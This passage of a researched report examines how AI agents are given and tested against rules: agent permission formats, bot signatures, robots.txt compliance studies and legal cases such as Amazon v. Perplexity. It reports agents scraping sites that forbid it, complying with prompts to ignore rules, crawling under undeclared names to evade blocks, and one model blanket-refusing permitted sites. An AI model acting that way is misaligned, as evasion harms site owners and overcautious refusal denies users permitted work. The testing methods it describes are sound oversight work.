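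The hash doesn't cover a tool's code or its MCP labels, so a server could start deleting files under the same description and still pass. Arango therefore overstates what the hash can do by presenting it as a way to detect changes in a tool's behaviour. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) recommends that developers update descriptions together with the code and that client applications stop using tools that don't match their descriptions.

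The three neutral formats put the same two rules in different places:

| | *agent-perms* | ADL | Agent Identity Protocol (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the `.env` ban covers | One tool | The file, however the agent opens it | One argument of one tool |
| Asking before `git push` | Yes | Only through a separate tool | Yes, for a tool call |
| How it matches commands | By their text | By name only | By patterns in a tool's arguments |
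| If no rule matches | Ask, in standard mode | Deny | Deny |
| What enforces the rules | Each agent | The software that runs the agent | A proxy |

Cao and Arango Gutierrez mention a working proxy that developers can install, but as with the other two formats, there appear to be no published figures on its use.

### Checking that a rule means what the company intended

The company can find many of these problems by listing actions and the result it expects for each, as in the table of Git commands above. The list should include actions the agent must still be able to take, because a policy that blocks everything would pass a test made up only of forbidden actions.

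*agent-perms* has a command that evaluates one action against a policy without running it:

```
agent-perms check --tool Bash --input "git push" \
  --policy-file canonical
```

This checks only how *agent-perms* interprets the rule, and Claude Code or Codex may interpret the converted version differently. The company should test the same list in each agent, using a fake `.env` file and a disposable repository, and repeat the test after every update. The Agent Identity Protocol has a monitor mode for testing a policy on real work. In this mode, the proxy records violations but still lets the calls through.

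Many companies will probably have an AI model write the rules from a sentence such as "ask before publishing code". Models made some mistakes in the ODRL translation experiments described earlier. Even if a model translated each rule correctly 95% of the time and its errors were independent, a policy with 20 rules would be entirely correct only about 36% of the time. Someone should write the test actions from the original sentence before seeing the model's rules, so that the tests don't repeat any mistakes in them.

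Tests cover only the cases that someone thought of. If the company puts a gateway in front of its tools and writes the policy in Cedar, it can check every possible request, because software can turn Cedar policies into logical formulas. To confirm that its policy never allows an unapproved push, the company can copy the policy, add a rule to the copy that forbids pushes without approval, and have the software compare the two versions. If both allow exactly the same requests, the original already blocked every unapproved push. If they differ, the software can produce a request that only the original allows, which shows the company what to fix. Margrave, a research tool from 2005, makes similar comparisons for a part of XACML.

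Such a proof covers only the actions that the policy distinguishes. If the gateway treats `git_push` and `run_command` as separate actions, the company can prove that no agent may use `git_push` without approval, even though an agent can still upload the same code through `run_command`.

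## Testing whether agents obey

A company can test its own coding agents against a list of forbidden actions. A hotel that publishes rules for agents that visit its website has to rely mostly on its server logs, and it can't say that an agent broke a rule until it knows which agent made the request.

### How a site can tell who is visiting

Programs that request web pages normally identify themselves in a line of text called the User-Agent header. The header of OpenAI's training crawler contains `GPTBot/1.3`. Any other program can send the same text, so a scraper can pose as GPTBot and leave OpenAI with the blame. An honest agent that drives a copy of Chrome may also need to identify itself as Chrome so that pages display properly.

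Some operators also publish the IP addresses their agents use, so a site can reject anything that calls itself GPTBot but comes from an unlisted address. This works well for a company with its own stable addresses, but an agent on a rented cloud server uses an address that belongs to the cloud platform. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, point out that little then connects the address to the company renting the server. Dedicated addresses are expensive and may have a bad reputation because of an earlier user.

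Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. Their draft belongs to Web Bot Auth, an IETF effort to let agents sign their requests cryptographically. Meunier (2025) announced the first drafts in May 2025, and the current one, from September 2026, is not yet a standard. Suppose the vendor of the hotel-booking agent uses it:

1. The vendor creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a file on its own website.
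2. Before each request, the agent uses the private key to sign the hotel's domain name, the vendor's web address, and the times at which the signature was created and will expire.
3. The agent sends the signature and the vendor's address along with the request.
4. The hotel's server fetches the public key from that address, or uses a copy it saved earlier.
5. The server checks that the signature fits the key and hasn't expired.
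6. If both checks succeed, the hotel records the request under the vendor's address and applies its own rules.

A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at that address signed those details. The hotel can then recognise the same party on its next visit, and limit or block it. The signature doesn't prove that the agent is honest or has read the hotel's rules, or that the traveller authorised a booking. A scraper can register a domain, sign every request correctly and move to a new domain when sites block the first one. Meunier and Major accept this, since they designed the protocol for honest agents that want sites to recognise them.

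The signature can also cover less than the hotel might assume. The draft requires the agent to sign the hotel's domain, but signing the page address and form contents is optional. If the agent signs only the minimum, anyone who copies a signed room search can use its signature to submit a booking at the same hotel until the signature expires. The draft recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours, which is a long time for a booking form.

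A missing signature doesn't show whether a request came from a person or an agent, because people's browsers don't sign their requests and the AI Agent Index found that hardly any agents do. The explainer *web-bot-auth* reports that Google is experimenting with signatures for Google-Agent, and that Cloudflare, Amazon Web Services and Vercel can already check them. But for now, a study limited to signed requests would leave out nearly every agent, so researchers mostly rely on the names that agents give themselves.

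### What companies promise when a user asks for a page

Assistants such as ChatGPT often open web pages while answering a question. OpenAI uses the name ChatGPT-User for these visits, GPTBot for training and OAI-SearchBot for search. It no longer promises to obey robots.txt under every one of these names.

Until December 2025, OpenAI's documentation applied robots.txt rules to all three names. The company then removed ChatGPT-User from that statement, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. OpenAI now says, "Because these actions are initiated by a user, robots.txt rules may not apply." It still tells advertisers that its automatic crawlers stop immediately when robots.txt disallows them.

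| Company | Name it uses for pages a user asks for | Does it follow robots.txt? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | It "may not apply", since December 2025 |
| Perplexity | Perplexity-User | Generally not |
| Google | Google-Agent | Generally not, since Google listed it in March 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude-User | Yes |

Anthropic's position seems to have been stable. Its help pages from October 2025 and August 2026 contain the same promise that its bots honour robots.txt and don't try to get past CAPTCHAs. In February 2026 it clarified that the promise covers Claude-User as well as its training and search crawlers. Search Engine Roundtable's *Anthropic Updates Crawler Docs* quotes Anthropic's warning that blocking Claude-User may make a site less visible in user-directed searches.

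A site owner who disallows ChatGPT-User in robots.txt has explicitly refused visits that the assistant makes at a user's request. The companies that ignore the file for such visits can still reasonably argue that people don't check robots.txt before opening a page in a browser, and that the assistant is opening the page for the same person. OpenAI says the rules "may not" apply to these visits, so owners can't tell when they do.

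Because these policies differ, a careful tester reports separately whether an agent followed the site's rule and whether it followed its operator's policy. If ChatGPT-User opens a page that the hotel has closed to it, the visit breaks the hotel's rule but no promise by OpenAI. The same visit by Claude-User would also break a promise by Anthropic.

### What server logs show

*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) reports six months of logs from websites the researchers set up. Nine AI crawlers visited uninvited, and seven obeyed robots.txt. Bytespider, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, fetched the file but ignored it. ChatGPT-User visited once and didn't fetch the file.

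The researchers also asked AI assistants to open a page on their site. The assistants built into ChatGPT and Meta's products obeyed the file. Of 23 crawlers run by third parties, only one fetched the file and obeyed it, and 20 never fetched it. The ChatGPT result is now out of date because OpenAI changed its policy a year later.

Logs alone can make a crawler look more obedient than it is, because it may stay away from a banned page that it would not have visited anyway. To address this, researchers in a 2025 experiment used three increasingly strict versions of robots.txt on one busy website, for two weeks each, and compared how crawlers behaved. Crawlers were less likely to obey strict rules, such as a ban on certain pages, than lenient ones. Because the test covered a single site, and the mix of visitors can change over six weeks, this pattern is more useful than any exact rate. The researchers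 also monitored other sites, whose robots.txt files stayed the same, to find out how often crawlers fetched the file.

TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2026) has the newest large set of figures, covering the first half of 2026. TollBit sells content licences and a paywall for bots, so it gains customers if publishers conclude that robots.txt doesn't work. According to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*, TollBit analysed identified bots from 40 vendors on the sites of 3,906 publishers.

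On European sites, about 15% of the identified AI page fetchers, which are agents that load pages to answer a user's question, reached addresses that the sites had disallowed. The violations were concentrated in a few products. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* reports that ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each opened disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named them. TollBit counts every request to a disallowed address, including ChatGPT-User's, even though OpenAI no longer promises that ChatGPT-User will avoid those addresses.

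An agent can only violate rules that sites have written, and sites name some agents much more often than others. Only 9% of European sites disallow Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) warns that a low count for a newer agent may therefore show only that few site owners have heard of it. Agents can be compared more fairly by the share of sites that named them and were visited anyway, as in the "nearly half" above, than by the number of violations.

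TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) put the share of AI bot requests that bypassed robots.txt at 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 and 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025. Those figures cover requests by all AI bots, while the 15% is for page fetchers on European sites, so the three numbers don't form a single trend.

All of these studies rely on visitors identifying themselves truthfully, so they can overcount or undercount violations. A scraper that calls itself ChatGPT-User adds false violations to OpenAI's record unless the researchers also check its IP address, while an agent that calls itself Chrome is missed. *terms.txt* (2026) cites Cloudflare's August 2025 report that Perplexity fetched pages under undeclared names and from changing networks after sites had disallowed its declared crawler. Cloudflare sells bot blocking, so it has a commercial interest in such findings. The studies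 also miss agents running in a traveller's own browser, because their requests can look exactly like the traveller's.

### ScrapeBench: agents with rules in front of them

Logs show where an agent went, but not whether it had been told the rules. In *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) controlled what each agent was told. They started with the 3,000 most visited websites and kept 1,895, of which 1,626 prohibit scraping in their terms of service or robots.txt and 269 don't. They then asked agents built on six AI models to scrape each site's home page. The agents' only tool fetched a web page, and they could use it up to five times per site.

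The researchers repeated the task with eight prompts. One didn't mention any rules, others linked to the rules or included their full text, and one told the agent to ignore them. Here is how often the agents stayed off the sites that prohibit scraping under four of those prompts:

| Model | Rules not mentioned | Links to the rules | Full text and a legal warning | Told to ignore the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
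| Claude Opus 4.6 | Near 0% | 41.5% | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Near 0% | 16.6% | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Near 0% | 4.7% | 62.7% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | Near 0% | 14.2% | 60.6% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 11% | 7.9% | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 Max | Near 0% | 7.6% | 13.8% | 1.7% |

When the prompt linked to each site's robots.txt and terms of service, GPT-5.2 opened robots.txt every time and the terms in 82.8% of cases, but still scraped most of the sites. Models complied much more often when the prompt included the text of these documents. GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini then complied more than 70% of the time, even without a legal warning.

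Claude's 99.7% in the last column is probably not the best result in the table, because with the same prompt Claude also refused 98.5% of the sites that don't prohibit scraping. The instruction to ignore the terms seems to have triggered a blanket refusal. With the rules pasted in and no warning, Claude refused 83.6% of the prohibited sites and 8.2% of the others, which is much better evidence that it was applying the rules. A test with only prohibited sites would have missed this difference.

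The researchers gave a similar task to 180 people, who decided whether to press a button to scrape each of 15 sites. With no mention of rules, people refused to scrape 48.9% of the prohibited sites and 38.9% of the others. People were more cautious than the agents but not very good at telling the two kinds of site apart.

The low scores do not necessarily show plain disobedience. On 1,024 of the 1,626 prohibited sites, the terms of service banned scraping but robots.txt did not. When agents gave a reason for scraping a prohibited site, it was usually that robots.txt allowed it (69.7% of the reasons given). Those agents had checked the machine-readable declaration and disregarded the prose terms. Another 18.5% of the reasons involved misreading the terms. However, agents gave a reason in fewer than half of the violations examined, and a stated reason may not be the real cause.

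The labels are also strict. A robots.txt file counted as a prohibition if it blocked an AI crawler by name, apparently even when the agent under test came from another company. A ban on ClaudeBot alone arguably doesn't apply to an agent built on Gemini. The scoring rule counted opening any ordinary page as scraping, so an agent that visited the home page just to look for a link to the terms would have failed.

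The models tested date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better. The experiment also used a bare fetching tool, while commercial products may add their own instructions or checks, so the results describe the models more than those products.

### Rules in the prompt and rules outside the model

Imperial and colleagues suggest that model providers could put the rules into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider gives its model. This would spare users from pasting in legal texts. But the table shows how much compliance would still depend on the model, and one vendor's agent could obey a site's rules while another's broke them. A prompt can also contain a forged copy of the rules that permits scraping. Most of the agents might well have accepted one, since they stopped checking the real pages once they had the text.

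Alternatively, the fetching tool could enforce robots.txt by reading the file before opening a page and refusing any address it disallows. The check would work the same way for Qwen and Claude, and telling the model to ignore the rules would have no effect. ScrapeBench didn't test such a tool, but its data allow a rough estimate of how much one could block. Robots.txt contained a relevant ban on 602 of the 1,626 prohibited sites, so the tool could have stopped the agents on at most 37% of them. The rest prohibited scraping only in their terms of service, which a program that parses robots.txt can't read.

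So the tool is reliable for the minority of sites with a machine-readable ban, while a good model with the terms in its prompt covers many more sites but less reliably. It makes sense to use both, relying on the tool wherever a program can evaluate the rule. Lee and Lee's experiment with trade documents, described earlier, is the closest direct comparison. Their gateway was more reliable than a duty stated in the prompt, but it also failed when names appeared in free text.

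A site can also enforce its rules itself. For domains that have joined its network since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare by default blocks training crawlers and agents that act for users from pages with ads. The block doesn't depend on an agent obeying robots.txt, but it works only if Cloudflare recognises the agent. It also blocks agents that would have followed a more permissive rule.

### A test that a site owner can run

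A hotel that wants to know whether a particular assistant obeys its robots.txt file can find out in a few days. It needs two folders, one of them closed:

```
User-Agent: *
Disallow: /check/closed/
```

If the file has a separate group for the assistant, the hotel must repeat the `Disallow` line there. The test then goes as follows:

1. Create 60 pages in `/check/closed/` and 60 in `/check/open/`. Give each page a random address and a different code word, and don't link to any of them.
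2. Make sure that no firewall or CAPTCHA treats the two folders differently.
3. Wait two days, so that stored copies of the old robots.txt file have time to expire.
4. In a new conversation for each page, ask the assistant to open the address and report the code word. Mix open and closed pages in random order.
5. Compare the answers with the server log.

Each trial needs a new page because assistants keep copies of pages. In TollBit's tests from 2025, ChatGPT reused a stored page for 30 minutes and Claude for at least 16 days. If the hotel used the same page for every trial, later answers might come from a copy and leave no trace in the log.

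The code words help to catch disguised visitors. Since nobody else knows the address, any visit to it almost certainly results from the request, whatever name the visitor gives:

| What the log shows | What the assistant answers | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| It fetched robots.txt but not the closed page | It can't open the page | It obeyed |
| Nothing | It can't open the page | Unclear; it may have used a stored robots.txt file or never tried |
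| A visit under its own name | The code word | It broke the hotel's rule |
| A visit under a browser's name or an unknown one | The code word | It broke the rule without identifying itself |

Suppose the assistant opens 57 of the 60 open pages and 12 of the 60 closed ones. The violation rate is 12 / 60, or 20%. With so few trials, the true rate could easily be higher or lower. The Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate this uncertainty, is

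$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the measured rate (0.20), $n$ is the number of trials (60) and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 12% to 32%. Narrowing it to about five percentage points on either side would take roughly 250 closed pages. If the assistant had opened none of the 60, the same formula would give a range from 0% to 6%, so even a perfect score doesn't rule out occasional violations.

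The open pages are the control. The assistant opened 95% of them, so technical trouble can't explain why it stayed off most of the closed ones. If it had opened only 30 of the 60 open pages, half of its attempts would have failed for some reason other than the rule. The same 12 visits to closed pages would then suggest that it breaks the rule about 40% of the time when it is able to.

The interval accounts only for chance variation among trials of one version of one product. An update could change every result, as OpenAI's change of policy may have done. The hotel should repeat the test every few months and record the dates.

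To test crawlers it didn't invite, the hotel has to link to both folders from an ordinary page and wait several weeks. It should count visits, or better still crawlers, rather than requests. If one crawler downloads 200 closed pages in a night, those downloads reflect a single decision to ignore the file, and treating them as independent trials would make the interval far too narrow. This version of the test can't show who was behind a visit made under a false name, because many programs could have followed the links.

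Testing agents that work in a user's own browser requires the first version of the test, with the tester running the browser. The log will probably show an ordinary copy of Chrome, but the secret address identifies the visit as the agent's. The test can't show how many of the hotel's real guests use such agents, or what those agents do when a guest is logged in.

The hotel can test a rule about actions in much the same way. It could publish agent-permissions.json with a rule requiring confirmation before a dummy booking form is submitted, then ask an agent to book the room. A second form without the rule serves as the control, because an agent that always asks before submitting may not have read the file. The log doesn't show whether the agent asked before booking, so the person running the agent has to record it.

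## Giving a declaration legal force

Suppose the hotel's test shows that an assistant opens pages the hotel has closed to it. The hotel can block the assistant, but it can take the vendor to court only if some law or contract gives the robots.txt file an effect. That effect can come from four places:

| Source of legal force | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A statute | A law requires companies to respect a signal | California's rules on selling personal data |
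| A contract | Someone agrees to follow the site's rules | Amazon's Conditions of Use |
| A court's reading of existing law | Judges decide whether ignoring a declaration breaks a more general law | Cases on hacking and copyright |
| A regulator's list | An authority names the formats that companies should recognise | The European Commission's planned list of opt-outs |

The web has been through this before with three privacy signals, which had very different results.

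### P3P: privacy policies that nobody checked

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a W3C standard from 2002, let websites describe their privacy practices in a form that browsers could read. The short version, called a compact policy, was a line of codes that a server sent with a cookie (a small piece of data that a site stores in the browser). Internet Explorer blocked some cookies if the compact policy was missing or unsatisfactory. This gave sites a reason to publish a policy that satisfied the browser, whether or not it was true.

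Leon, Cranor and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University collected compact policies from 33,139 websites for *Token Attempt* (2010). Their software found errors in 11,176 of them, about a third. Thousands of sites used identical invalid policies that people had recommended online as a way around Internet Explorer's cookie blocking. Under the browser's default settings, 98% of the invalid policies left cookies unblocked.

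The software could detect only invalid codes and contradictions. A correctly written policy could still be false, so the share of policies that misdescribed a site may have been higher than the share the software flagged. Leon and colleagues called on regulators to act against companies with erroneous policies. US consumer law already prohibited deceptive privacy statements, but no regulator seems to have punished a site over its compact policy as a warning to others.

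### Do Not Track: one bit with several meanings

Do Not Track went in the other direction, from the visitor to the site. A browser with the setting turned on sent the line `DNT: 1` with every request. The signal was easy to read, but companies couldn't agree on what complying with it required. Privacy advocates wanted sites to stop collecting data about people's browsing, while many advertisers were willing only to stop using the data to target ads.

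Microsoft made the dispute worse in 2012 by announcing that Internet Explorer 10 would send the Do Not Track signal by default. Advertisers objected that a default didn't express users' choice. A W3C working group spent more than seven years on the standard and closed in January 2019 because too few companies honoured the signal to justify continuing.

No US law required websites to honour the Do Not Track signal. A 2013 California law made sites disclose how they responded to it, so a site could comply by stating that it ignored the signal.

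A German court later gave some force to the Do Not Track header, which sites had ignored for a decade. In 2023 the Berlin regional court ruled against LinkedIn, which had told users that it didn't respond to the signal. EU data protection law lets people object to certain uses of their data by automated means, and the court considered the signal a valid way to do so.

### Global Privacy Control: a similar signal with a statute behind it

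Global Privacy Control (GPC), which dates from 2020, is technically almost the same as Do Not Track, with the browser sending `Sec-GPC: 1`. But GPC's designers tied it to California residents' existing right to tell a business not to sell their personal data. The state's rules require businesses to treat such a signal as a valid request, and the right now also covers sharing data for targeted advertising across websites.

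California has enforced this. In August 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million after the attorney general accused it of ignoring GPC and selling customers' data without saying so. In September 2025 the retailer Tractor Supply agreed to pay the state's privacy agency $1.35 million over several violations, including a failure to honour opt-out signals. From January 2027 another California law will require browsers to offer a setting that sends such a signal.

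Compliance is still far from complete. In *Mixed Signals* (2025), Consumer Reports and researchers at Wesleyan University used GPC to send opt-out requests to 40 online retailers, then looked for ads that followed the shopper to other websites. Twelve of the retailers appeared to ignore the request. The sample is small, and ads are indirect evidence because a company can sell data without showing the shopper an ad. Still, the study shows that fines against a few companies haven't made the signal reliable everywhere.

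| | P3P | Do Not Track | GPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares | The site, about itself | The visitor | The visitor |
| Agreed meaning | Yes, but complicated | No | Yes, from the law |
| Specific legal duty | None to publish a true compact policy | None in the US to obey | Yes, in California and several other states |
| Result | Many invalid policies | Widely ignored | Partial compliance and fines |

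Three cases can't prove that a signal works if and only if a law supports it. P3P relied on sites to describe themselves honestly, which is a different task from obeying someone else's request. Do Not Track and GPC are a much closer match, and their syntax is almost identical, so syntax can't explain why companies treated them differently. But California law gave GPC a definition and a penalty at the same time, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Perhaps a precise definition alone would have persuaded more companies to honour Do Not Track.

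GPC was also easier to give legal force than most declarations for agents would be, because it makes only one request, about a practice that a statute already defined. No statute defines "message another guest" or "submit a booking form without final approval".

### How EU copyright law gives an opt-out its effect

The EU has come closest to giving web declarations about AI a general legal effect. Its 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of content to find patterns. Article 4(3), as W3C (2025) quotes it, removes this permission if the rightsholder has "expressly reserved" the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means".

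The declaration takes effect through copyright law. Copying a protected photo normally requires permission, the mining exception removes that requirement, and the reservation restores it. If an AI company then copies the photo for training without a licence, the photographer can sue for copyright infringement. At least where EU law applies, the company can't defend itself by arguing that following a preference signal is optional.

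Only a rightsholder can reserve rights, so a hotel that publishes a photographer's pictures may need the photographer's authority to reserve rights in them. A separate exception lets research organisations mine works for scientific research despite a reservation. A reservation also covers only copying, so it can't help the hotel against an agent that fills in forms.

### What counts as machine-readable

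The leading case concerns a picture by the German photographer Robert Kneschke. LAION, a non-profit organisation, downloaded it from a stock-photo site in 2021 while building a dataset of images and captions. The site's terms of use banned automated programs, but the ban was written in ordinary English.

In September 2024 the Hamburg regional court ruled for LAION under the scientific research exception. It also suggested, without deciding the point, that a reservation in ordinary language could be machine-readable because AI systems can understand such text. In December 2025 the higher regional court in Hamburg also ruled for LAION but set a stricter standard, which the title of Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* sums up as "Machine-Readable but Still Not Actionable". The reservation had to be one that software could process automatically and act on, and Kneschke hadn't shown that the technology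 of 2021 could do this with the site's ordinary-language reservation.

Under that reasoning, the answer depends on when the copy was made. Today's models read terms of service easily, so a court could treat the same sentence as machine-readable for a copy made in 2026. But agents in ScrapeBench sometimes misread the terms, and a crawler that fetches billions of pages may not use a large model on each one, so a rightsholder who relies only on prose is taking an avoidable risk.

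A robots.txt file isn't automatically enough either. In October 2024 an Amsterdam court heard a claim by the publisher DPG Media against HowardsHome, a news-monitoring service. DPG's file refused certain AI crawlers by name, but HowardsHome's wasn't among them, and the court did not accept the file as an effective reservation of rights against HowardsHome. If other courts follow that view, refusing by purpose, as with `train-ai=n` or the shared opt-out of October 2026, is legally safer than listing crawlers by name.

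These national decisions don't bind courts in other EU countries. The Hamburg judges allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

### The code of practice and the Commission's list

Article 53(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. The general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. According to Cooper, most of the largest American and European model companies have signed it. A company that refuses to sign must still have such a policy.

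Measure 1.3 of the code commits signatories to following robots.txt and other machine-readable protocols. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on guidance on machine-readable opt-out protocols*, these include protocols adopted by European or international standards organisations. It may be unclear to signatories which ones these are. Besides AIPREF's drafts, Wolters Kluwer lists TDMRep, TDM·AI, C2PA and IPTC PLUS, all of which can carry an opt-out. The last two attach information to individual media files, so a refusal can stay with a photo after someone copies it to another site, which a robots.txt rule can't do.

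The Commission wants to settle this with a list of opt-out protocols. It consulted companies and rightsholders from 1 December 2025 to an extended deadline of 23 January 2026, according to CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols*. The first list is meant to combine the consultation results with a 2025 study by the EU's intellectual property office, according to Open Future (2026), a think tank that responded. *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We*, by the picture agency association CEPIC, summarises the two tests as technical feasibility and broad acceptance.

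The next step was a series of discussions, to which the Commission would invite the code's signatories by default. SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* reports that the Commission planned to publish the list the groups generally agreed on and review it at least every two years. As of early December 2026, more than ten months after the consultation closed, the Commission doesn't appear to have published a final list.

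Project DISCO, a blog run by a technology trade association, argues that the Commission should leave the choice of formats to international bodies such as the IETF instead of "picking winners". The argument has some merit, because a format can change several times in two years, and companies might spend money supporting one that few publishers use. But the IETF group still has no finished standard, and until it does, photographers and publishers have to guess which form of refusal a court will accept.

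Listing several formats would probably do less harm than choosing a single one. AI companies could build support for a known set, and a publisher could choose one that suits its content. A signatory would find it much harder to argue that it couldn't have been expected to read a listed format. The list wouldn't settle every lawsuit, since Article 4(3) doesn't mention a list and a court could accept a reservation in an unlisted format.

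### Does ignoring robots.txt break any US law?

The United States has no equivalent of Article 4(3), so American site owners have tried to enforce robots.txt under older laws. No US court is known to have ruled that ignoring the file is unlawful in itself.

In December 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had illegally circumvented technical protection for copyrighted works by ignoring robots.txt. The ban on circumvention covers measures that effectively control access, such as encryption, and the judge compared robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass. A crawler can ignore the file without bypassing any barrier. Ziff Davis could still pursue its claim that OpenAI had infringed its copyright by copying the articles, and the outcome of that claim doesn't depend on robots.txt.

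Robots.txt may still matter as evidence, because a clear refusal can help to show that a company knew it lacked permission. The absence of a refusal is weaker evidence of consent. In 2013 another New York judge, in a case between the Associated Press and the news-monitoring service Meltwater, declined to treat the lack of a robots.txt ban as an implied licence to copy articles.

A site has a stronger claim under contract law if it can show that somebody agreed to its terms. LinkedIn's dispute with the data company hiQ is an example. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that scraping public profiles probably didn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law. But the lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the case ended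 in 2022 with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

Agreement is harder to show for visitors without an account. In January 2024 a California federal judge rejected Meta's contract claim against Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data, because Meta's terms didn't cover scraping public pages while logged out. A hotel may therefore have a good contract claim when an agent uses a guest's account but a poor one when an agent reads its public price list without logging in.

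### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's case against Perplexity involved logged-in customers, but the early rulings were about hacking law. Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that its AI products had no permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to send a User-Agent name that Amazon could have used to recognise Comet's Assistant.

The lower court's injunction in March 2026 had put the site's refusal above the customer's permission (Cooley, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*, 2026). The judge had a precedent from 2016, when the Ninth Circuit held in a case between Facebook and Power Ventures that a site could revoke a third party's access even though users had willingly shared their passwords (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026).

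On 4 August the Ninth Circuit took a different route. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges reasoned as follows:

1. "Whoever" means a person or an organisation. The Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".
2. Somebody using the tool must therefore have accessed Amazon's computers.
3. The user's own browser sent every request to Amazon. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon directly.
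4. So the user accessed Amazon, and Perplexity did not.

The judges distinguished the Power Ventures case because the court there had focused on authorisation and assumed that the company itself had accessed Facebook. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make criminals of people who use an AI browser. EFF, a digital-rights group that had filed a brief in the case, called the result legally and technically right.

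Under the third step, the outcome depends on how the agent is built. If it runs in a browser on its vendor's servers, those servers contact Amazon directly, and Ropes & Gray warn that this could lead to a different result. The distinction is odd for the customer, who might give the same instruction and receive the same item either way, but it is natural for a law about who enters a computer.

The opinion is also narrower than some of the coverage suggests. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, and a footnote preserves Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, goes further than the judges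 did by writing that retailers and publishers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar.

Amazon petitioned the court to reconsider, complaining that the ruling had "degraded website owners’ ability to set the terms" for agents entering their systems, as quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

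Amazon then filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law instead of hacking law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). If Amazon can prove that the court misunderstood how the servers worked, the third step above may need to be reconsidered.

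### Amazon blocks Meta's Muse

The evening before, Amazon had begun to block Muse, Meta's personal agent. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an "unauthorized AI agent" violated the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon had asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, and Meta had declined.

Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to capture and store customers' login details. It also objected that agents skip the personalised parts of its pages. Meta had said at launch that Muse can use passwords and payment methods from secure storage without seeing them. This may answer part of the complaint about login details, but not the one about identification.

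Amazon couldn't have used robots.txt to block Meta's Muse even if Meta had wanted to obey it. There was no User-Agent name to put in the file (Manic, 2026, *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*). Amazon had changed its terms in March to require AI agents to identify themselves (FashionUnited, *US judge bans AI bot from shopping on Amazon*), but this rule is part of a contract, not a file that an agent checks before it visits.

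The block worked without a court order, which shows that a large site can often enforce its refusal by technical means and leave the other side to find a legal argument. A small hotel has the same contractual rights but may be unable to detect the agent.

### When the user says yes and the site says no

The Ninth Circuit's decision seems to favor the user's permission over the site's refusal, but the customer who accessed Amazon's computers also accepted Amazon's conditions. The customer's permission may therefore protect the agent's vendor from liability under hacking law while putting the customer in breach of contract.

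Amazon could close that customer's account. Suing the vendor under that contract is harder, since Amazon would have to show that the vendor had accepted the terms itself or had unlawfully caused customers to break them. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman raises the possibility of claims directly against users. He sees a bad outcome either way, because letting every site forbid agents by contract may expose ordinary people to legal risks they know nothing about, but a site that has clearly refused agents has some claim to the law's support.

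Amazon's spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a delivery app advertises the restaurant's food to its own customers, whereas Muse uses the shopper's existing Amazon account to buy something the shopper could buy by hand. Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep people looking at its pages, because it earned $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025.

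Amazon wants to know when it is dealing with an agent and to be able to refuse the agent's purchases. A site has a good reason to want the first, because agents can make many more requests than people and can be hijacked. Its reason for refusing an ordinary purchase that the customer has approved is weaker. At present, though, the law treats the two much alike, and an agent that identifies itself mainly makes itself easier to block, which discourages honesty.

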